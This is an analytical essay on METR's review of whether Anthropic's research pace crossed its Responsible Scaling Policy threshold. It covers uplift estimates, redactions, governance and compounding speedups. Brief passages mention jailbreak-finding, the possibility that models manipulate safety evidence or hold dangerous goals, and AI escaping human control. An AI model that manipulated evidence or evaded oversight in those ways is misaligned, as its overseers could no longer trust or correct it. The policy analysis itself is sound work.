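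Suppose a researcher finishes in one day what would once have taken twelve. Three of those twelve days would have gone to experiments the researcher would have run anyway, and the other nine to extra checks that are a third as valuable. The day's work is then worth six ordinary days. With an uplift of 6 instead of 12, the same model gives a pace of 1.7 to 2 times the old one, so whether uplift measures speed or value determines which side of the threshold the company falls on.

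The change over time may be more informative than the level. When Anthropic surveyed its researchers about Mythos Preview, their answers averaged about 4. People who exaggerated in that survey probably exaggerated in October too, so some of the rise is likely to be real. But the earlier figure comes from a survey and the later one from a Slack poll, and staff enthusiastic about a new model may be quicker to vote in a poll.

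### Estimates in Anthropic's later system cards

Anthropic also updated its estimates in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models' abilities and safety. Mowshowitz reports that in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In the card for a recent version of Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, the estimate was about 1.7. It rose to about 1.9 when METR included more internal models.

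Changes in the evidence explain the differences between these figures better than an acceleration in progress over a few weeks does. The first figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with the other two and with Anthropic's private July estimate of just under two. The change from the second to the third comes at least partly from adding models. The system cards do show that Anthropic was publicly reporting a considerable speedup before METR published its assessment. That speedup was larger than some informed outsiders had expected, including Greenblatt, who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

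Data on who does Anthropic's research point to the stage of automation that METR described. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. These dates depend on a recent trend continuing through the parts of research that are hardest to automate. The extrapolation also implies that people were still leading most of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. The pace of research can double at that stage if AI does enough of the work under human direction.

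### What this says about July

More than three-quarters of METR's recent period had passed by July 15, so the July pace had a large effect on the result. Later models also provide evidence about that pace, because a model that reached Anthropic's staff in September or October contains ideas that researchers tested over the summer, and its score reflects how quickly they were working then. The newest models therefore made it more plausible both that the change was lasting and that Anthropic was already moving at the faster pace in July.

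But a yearly average is compatible with very different paces on a particular date. In each of these invented histories, the average from October 2025 to October 2026 is 1.9 times the old pace:

| Invented history | Average pace up to mid-July | Pace in mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1.9 all year | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rising evenly from 1 to 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 for six months, then 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

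In the second history, Anthropic's average pace was still below two in July, but its current pace was well above two. In the third, the average was above two, but the current pace was below it. The policy doesn't specify how long the recent period is, so someone could argue for or against a crossing in either case. Evidence that the new trend lasted counts against the third history but doesn't distinguish between the first two.

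Even if the pace was steady, the estimate is also too imprecise to settle the question. With a central figure of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance of a true doubling is a little under half, before allowing for the other assumptions METR tested. This is consistent with the METR review's finding that a crossing by July was plausible, but it doesn't support a stronger claim in either direction.

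AI's share in July is even harder to estimate, because METR's judgments apply to late 2025 and October 2026. If the share had risen evenly from 30% in October 2025 to 80% a year later, it would have been about 70% in mid-July. It could have been below half if it started lower or rose mostly late in that period, perhaps after Anthropic's staff had learned to use Mythos 5 and Model 2. Even a share below half could plausibly be a substantial part of the speedup, which is all the policy's second condition requires. It is less certain whether the pace itself had doubled by July.

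## How much of the review can outsiders check?

Outsiders can read the threshold and the public statement that METR criticized, but they can't see the private figures METR used to calculate a factor of 1.97. The review's main conclusion, that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, holds up fairly well without those figures, because calling something plausible takes little evidence. Anyone who wants a firmer answer has to trust METR's reading of records that Anthropic supplied.

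### The terms of access

Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic gave METR more than METR had expected but could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

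Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the two documents METR published on November 5. METR's approach to risk assessment, set out on October 14, allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. So Anthropic couldn't remove important evidence without readers finding out, though they might not know which conclusion it supported.

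Withholding access can limit a review more than redaction does. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, which matters to the risk because faster AI research is less dangerous if safety research keeps up. If Anthropic had allowed the check and then redacted the data, METR might still have published a conclusion.

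Anthropic announced METR's "employee-like access" on October 15, nine weeks into the eleven-week assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In the announcement, Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That would bring METR's knowledge closer to Anthropic's, but it could also increase how much METR knows that the public doesn't.

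### What Anthropic redacted

The two November documents differ in how much Anthropic removed. In the review of the Risk Report, METR says it describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. In the October assessment, METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The phrase "mostly redacted" in Brinsa's title therefore applies to the assessment, not the review. But METR did the review as part of the same high-access project, so some of the evidence missing from the assessment may also have influenced the review.

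The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main things METR saw but could not describe publicly. Each would help to answer a question about the threshold:

| Evidence missing from the public assessment | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | Was research speeding up before finished models showed it? |
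| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Did better methods cause the faster pace? |
| Details of bottlenecks | Will progress probably accelerate further? |
| Details of forecasts | Should Anthropic "expect" a doubling? |

The last two questions come almost directly from the wording of Anthropic's policy. METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck, but readers can't see which possible bottlenecks it considered or how close any of them was to slowing the company down.

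The public version is mostly the benchmark analysis, along with METR's estimate of AI's share and its account of what staff said. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that this is only the case it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, since METR said it relied on more than benchmarks. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Someone who read the full version could reasonably come to a different view.

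### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument, because if the danger is that AI progress outruns oversight, publishing how one company doubled its pace could make the danger worse. Anthropic doesn't hide that it is also a commercial argument.

The reason for the redactions applies better to some of the missing evidence than to the rest. A competitor could use details of Anthropic's bottlenecks to decide where to spend money. A bare estimate of how much faster Anthropic's algorithms were improving would be less useful because it wouldn't show how Anthropic had achieved the speedup, although it might persuade the competitor to invest more in the same kind of work. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic redacted the right material, because Anthropic made the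 redactions unilaterally and some are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover.

Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

A British parliamentary committee has since tried to see the missing evidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full October assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter on December 4, describing the redactions as a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026).

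Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. Byrne has the better argument here, because other developers would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but its letter did not mention them.

A confidential copy would let the committee confirm that the redacted passages contain roughly what METR implies. Judging whether METR interpreted them correctly takes technical expertise, so a second evaluator with the same access would be a better check on that. Anthropic says it also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with more, so it could ask one of them for a second opinion on the same evidence.

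### Reviews with less access

METR's earlier work on Anthropic's models had different terms, and Anthropic had more formal control over the text:

| METR's publication | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September 1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and METR's own tests | Could review and edit, but METR approved the final text |
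| Misalignment review, October 20 | Internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact |
| Automated R&D review, November 5 | Private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| October assessment, November 5 | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information |

The October 20 review is the closest comparison, because it covers another section of the same Risk Report. Anthropic could have stopped the review's publication but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from Anthropic, but kept all their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

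Anthropic thus left intact the review it had the most power over, but removed a great deal from another assessment. The most likely explanation is that the October 20 review contained much less for Anthropic to protect. Reviewers who only read a report can criticize its reasoning without revealing much about how the company trains its models. Studying training data and forecasts gives reviewers better evidence, but a company wants to keep much of that evidence from its competitors.

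Outsiders may be unable to check a review even if it has no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues used the internal Risk Report, but Anthropic published a redacted version. Readers can't fully test the reviewers' judgment of an argument without seeing the passages Anthropic took out.

The November terms are still better for the public than a veto. If a company can block a review, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical or only the ones it would tolerate. There is no sign that Anthropic used its veto this way, and it let METR publish a very critical review in May. But under the November terms, METR could contradict Anthropic's public account of its own speed without permission to publish.

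### Which claims can readers verify?

The review's main claims differ a lot in how much trust they require:

| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The threshold requires a doubled pace, with AI as a plausible cause | Fully: Anthropic publishes the policy |
| Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two | Fully: the statement is in the public Risk Report |
| Anthropic privately thought it might exceed two | Only METR's account, though Anthropic could have redacted it |
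| A leading indicator implied 1.97 | Not at all: the figures are in the private report |
| "Roughly two" would have been more informative | The reasoning, but not the estimate behind it |
| The July models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Partly: the published benchmark analysis allows for it |
| Catastrophic risk from those models was low | Partly: METR published its tests of Mythos 5, but Anthropic never released Model 2 |

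METR's account of Anthropic's private estimate is more reliable than most claims about a confidential document. The account is mildly embarrassing to Anthropic, which had the right to remove it, so Anthropic would probably have objected if METR had misquoted the report.

The figure of 1.97 is harder to assess. Without the underlying data, outsiders can't repeat the calculation or find out how much a different baseline would change the result.

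METR's published benchmark estimates are enough by themselves to make a doubling plausible, so a reader could ignore all the redacted evidence and still agree with METR's verdict on the threshold. The redacted evidence matters more for the October assessment's stronger conclusion that a doubling was likely.

Even the published benchmark results require some trust in Anthropic, which supplied the scores for its unreleased models. METR could compare those scores with other records and question the staff who understood them, which would make a large error or deception harder to sustain. But readers still have to trust that Anthropic supplied accurate data and that METR interpreted it correctly.

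Some of this will get easier to check. If Anthropic releases later models, outsiders can test whether they continue the faster trend. That could confirm that the pace had changed for good, but it wouldn't show how much of the change AI had caused.

### How far to trust METR's judgment

How useful METR's verdict is to someone who can't see the evidence depends on how often METR would be wrong. Suppose a reader of the public evidence thinks there is a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and then learns that METR, having seen much more, considers a doubling likely. If METR would reach that verdict 80% of the time when the pace had doubled and 30% of the time when it hadn't, the reader's estimate should rise to 64%. If the figures were 60% and 40%, it should rise only to 50%. METR has too short a record of judging research speed for anyone to know which pair of figures is closer to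 the truth.

METR's finances give some reassurance. The organization says it is funded by donations and discloses any conflict of interest it cannot resolve. In its October announcement, Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Operational independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. METR still criticized both the redactions and Anthropic's public wording, though readers can't know whether concern about access made any of its criticism milder.

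METR also disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Turning down the offer removed the most obvious incentive to please Anthropic, and the colleague's review helps guard against any influence the talks had before then.

It isn't clear which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. A large speedup makes its August statement look too cautious, but it also makes Claude look useful and supports the company's public case for slowing the industry down. The chance that the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic, which supplied the data, therefore adds little to its credibility.

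Even outsiders who trust METR's honesty still need to know whether its methods are sound. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), giving a personal view in September, argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk about auditing companies' claims about risk.

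The same problem affects the measurement of research speed. A financial auditor can keep a company's ledgers confidential because readers know the accounting rules the auditor applied. METR had no such rules for measuring how fast Anthropic was improving its models. If Anthropic and its evaluators agreed in advance on the baseline, the index and how to credit AI for a speedup, readers would have to take much less on trust, even if Anthropic kept the same data private.

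## How did Anthropic and others respond, and what follows if the threshold is crossed?

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to finishing certain protections and requires outside review in some cases. It does not require the company to stop training or releasing models, though it could require a delay, depending on the position of Anthropic's competitors. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. But it based this on models it expects to build, so it is unclear how many of these consequences apply yet.

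### What the policy requires

Most of the protections are ones Anthropic had not finished in August. Anthropic expects to complete them whatever its competitors do, but it has not set a deadline for doing so once it crosses the threshold, and it has not promised to pause if they are late.

Anthropic has partly finished at least one of them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and compared the system with the bug bounties Anthropic ran between April and September. It declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. But the comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons, and the policy calls for better testing of deployment safeguards in general. Anthropic had also launched its ambitious security projects by April, but the policy requires it to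 complete them.

Anthropic has a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Once a developer's models reach the threshold, it should be able to make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal them, which probably means meeting the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. It should also be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. By then AI may be doing much of the safety analysis, so the developer should consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

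Whether it has to delay development depends on what it knows about its competitors:

| Anthropic's evidence about competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a model past the threshold | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
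| Strong evidence that one has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safety is poor or unknown | No promise to delay |

The last row probably describes the most common situation, because companies rarely have clear evidence about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even when it has not promised one, but whether to pause would then be up to Anthropic's judgment at the time.

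The first version of the policy was stricter because it included a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The commitment to pause was therefore less binding than it looked. Still, it made pausing the default, so Anthropic would have had to explain a decision to continue, whereas continuing is now the default.

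Anthropic must arrange a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic would ask them to publish within 30 days. They would also have to say whether the redactions were reasonable. METR's autumn review was similar in many ways, but the policy didn't require it because Anthropic had not concluded that any of its models had crossed the threshold.

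### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy. Their judgment matters a lot here because the size of AI's contribution is hard to state exactly, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in response to METR.

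The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterward. They have to approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. The Trust can also demand an external review.

According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and considers it a good governance body rather than a safety body. No outside evaluator has a vote, so METR's view that a crossing was plausible could not change the threshold's official status.

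### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic said in the November 2 version of the documents for its planned initial public offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the version filed on November 10, in which Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

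Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The determination is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, an assessment it called uncertain. The policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

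The threshold's other condition, a model that could replace the whole research staff, does not seem to have been a factor. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. But METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and Anthropic said the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

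Anthropic had a legal reason to be careful, because a company that misleads investors about an important risk can be liable for their losses. By November 17 it planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Legal caution could explain why Anthropic warned that it "may" meet the threshold. It is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's later statement that it had met the threshold, because Anthropic had already warned investors of the possibility.

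The timing doesn't show that METR's review caused the change. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had already written that it might imminently meet the threshold. But METR had been working with Anthropic since August, and Anthropic could redact the review, so it probably knew METR's findings well before the public did.

Another revision to the filing is relevant to the July dispute. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. Because Anthropic has identified an acceleration late before, it has more reason to treat an estimate just below two as a possible crossing of the threshold.

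Even so, the determination is not an admission that Anthropic was wrong in August. As Zinner notes, METR wrote that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had been "a key factor" in keeping progress fast since then. Anthropic could reasonably have expected less acceleration in July than in November.

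The new determination is even harder for outsiders to check than the July estimate. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The forecasts METR saw are among the redacted evidence.

### Does the determination trigger anything?

The compulsory review and the delay promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed the threshold. But a doubled pace describes a company's progress over time rather than a single model. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of models it hasn't built yet, it could argue that it has no highly capable model, so these rules don't apply.

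The strongest delay promise is an exception, because a highly capable model that Anthropic will "imminently develop" could also trigger it. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was about to build such a model, so the promise probably has little practical effect.

On November 10, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of the determination and would report further. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. That report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic also has 30 days to analyze any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those of earlier models, but that period starts only when Anthropic decides it is using such a model.

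The simplest solution would be to treat every new frontier model as highly capable for as long as the threshold is met. The outside review would then cover the models Anthropic is using while its progress is unusually fast, when review is most useful. Otherwise, Anthropic could meet its threshold without any change in how its models are reviewed.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra concluded on November 6, four days before Anthropic's filing, that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra relied on METR's findings about observed progress, not on forecasts. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra reads the policy as requiring these two conditions for the threshold to be crossed.

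Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence. The post interprets the policy but adds no new measurement to METR's findings, so it has the same weaknesses as the published estimate.

The policy's history gives Cotra some support. The February version described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Across the industry, progress sped up in spring 2024, so for most of that period it was slower than in METR's baseline, which ran to October 2025. Against the February baseline, Anthropic's factor would probably have been higher than 1.9. But under the current policy, the threshold also requires twice the progress Anthropic would expect without AI, and METR's central estimates fall short of that.

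### How much faster must researchers work?

Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping researchers (the "uplift") if it has doubled the pace of progress. The answer indicates how much the work inside Anthropic must have changed, but it doesn't affect whether the company has crossed the threshold, since the policy doesn't mention uplift.

Cotra's answer is 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. Methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast, and the labor multiple is the square of that. The lower end allows for the possibility that the speedup is somewhat less than a doubling and that AI may not have caused all of it.

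Squaring is correct only if labor and experimental computing power matter equally and that computing power grows as before. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumption | Labor needed for methods to improve 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labor and experimental compute matter equally (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Labor matters slightly more (exponent of 0.55, from Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
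| Labor matters less (exponent of 0.4) | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| As in Cotra's case, but experimental compute is double its old path | 2 | 4.5 |
| Compute is harder to replace with labor (elasticity of 0.8) | 4.6 | 13.7 |
| Compute is much harder to replace (elasticity of 0.5) | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, researchers soon run out of computing power to test their ideas, so even infinitely fast researchers could not quite double the rate of discovery. If METR is right that AI caused most of a near-doubling in overall progress, this case cannot describe Anthropic, unless the company also bought much more experimental compute or AI helped it get more out of each experiment. Cotra's model leaves out the second possibility, though AI could obviously help by choosing better experiments and catching errors before a long run.

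Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest discoveries are made first, and notes that this "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. The match only weakly supports either number, because reasonable assumptions give anything from about 2 to 16. A reported uplift of 3 or 6 would also have fitted some version of the model.

### If the speedup compounds

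Cotra worries more about what happens next, because better models should speed up researchers even more. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this implies superintelligence within a year, and considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose a company now makes two years' worth of old progress in 12 months, and every further two years' worth multiplies its pace by the same amount:

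| Pace multiplied by | Time for the next two years' worth of progress | Limit on the total time, however much progress follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 3 years |
| 1.1 | 10.9 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 12 months | None |

The last column is not a forecast, because progress can't be unlimited. The question is whether it would slow before or after AI far surpassed people. Nobody has measured the multiplier, and it can't be worked out from one measured doubling, because a company that has doubled its pace once could be in any of these rows.

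This is also why the policy requires more than a doubling. In the bottom row, Anthropic would keep moving at twice its old speed. That would strain safety testing and regulation, but it would not be the runaway process Anthropic fears most. Further acceleration is part of the policy's test, so Anthropic implied that it expects this when it declared the threshold met.

### Was the result surprising?

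Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusions but thinks they should not have surprised anyone. People inside the labs had been saying publicly that what they knew pointed to rapid acceleration, so outsiders should have expected an evaluator who saw the same information to react the same way. Mowshowitz's own views changed only slightly, and Mowshowitz thinks anyone whose views changed a lot had made a mistake earlier.

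This has some merit, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. But AI companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, so it was reasonable to discount what insiders said until someone independent had looked at the data. Mowshowitz also endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence METR could not publish.

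METR's own figures provide the best case for doubting Cotra's conclusion. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4. If that is the true factor and AI caused the whole increase, Cotra's model requires an uplift of only 2.6 to 3.2. That is close to the 2.5 Kwa estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code, though his estimate is for the spring, when staff were using weaker models. On this reading, Anthropic has sped up considerably but is well short of a doubling, and its staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

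Cotra's reading better fits the staff reports and METR's main estimate. METR also had the redacted evidence and still thought a doubling was likely, which counts against the lower figure. Anthropic's determination is weaker evidence here than it may seem, because the company explicitly did not base it on progress observed in current models.

### Anthropic's later steps

Later in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay came about three weeks after Anthropic declared the threshold met, but the timing alone does not show that the determination or METR's review caused it.

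Another step, which bears more directly on the threshold, is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait slows the process in which one model helps build the next and gives the company time to look for problems before a model can influence its successor. But research loses very little speed, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 10% faster, two weeks without it means losing about 1.4 days of progress.

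The training delay may not slow progress much either, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is more useful for gaining time to work on protections than for bringing the pace back below the threshold.

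Anthropic also has a strong incentive not to slow down much. In October, Mowshowitz read the original share filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, and that its core business plan was to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails. The November delay goes a little further toward slowing down than his reading suggested. But on this account, Anthropic is still asking investors to fund the process that its Responsible Scaling Policy treats as a danger sign.

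Any agreement to slow down together would need a common measure of progress. OpenAI had suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and he expected its use to push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. If so, a company could double its pace on an index such as AECI while its perplexity improved no faster than before, and a limit based on perplexity would miss the acceleration that Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect.
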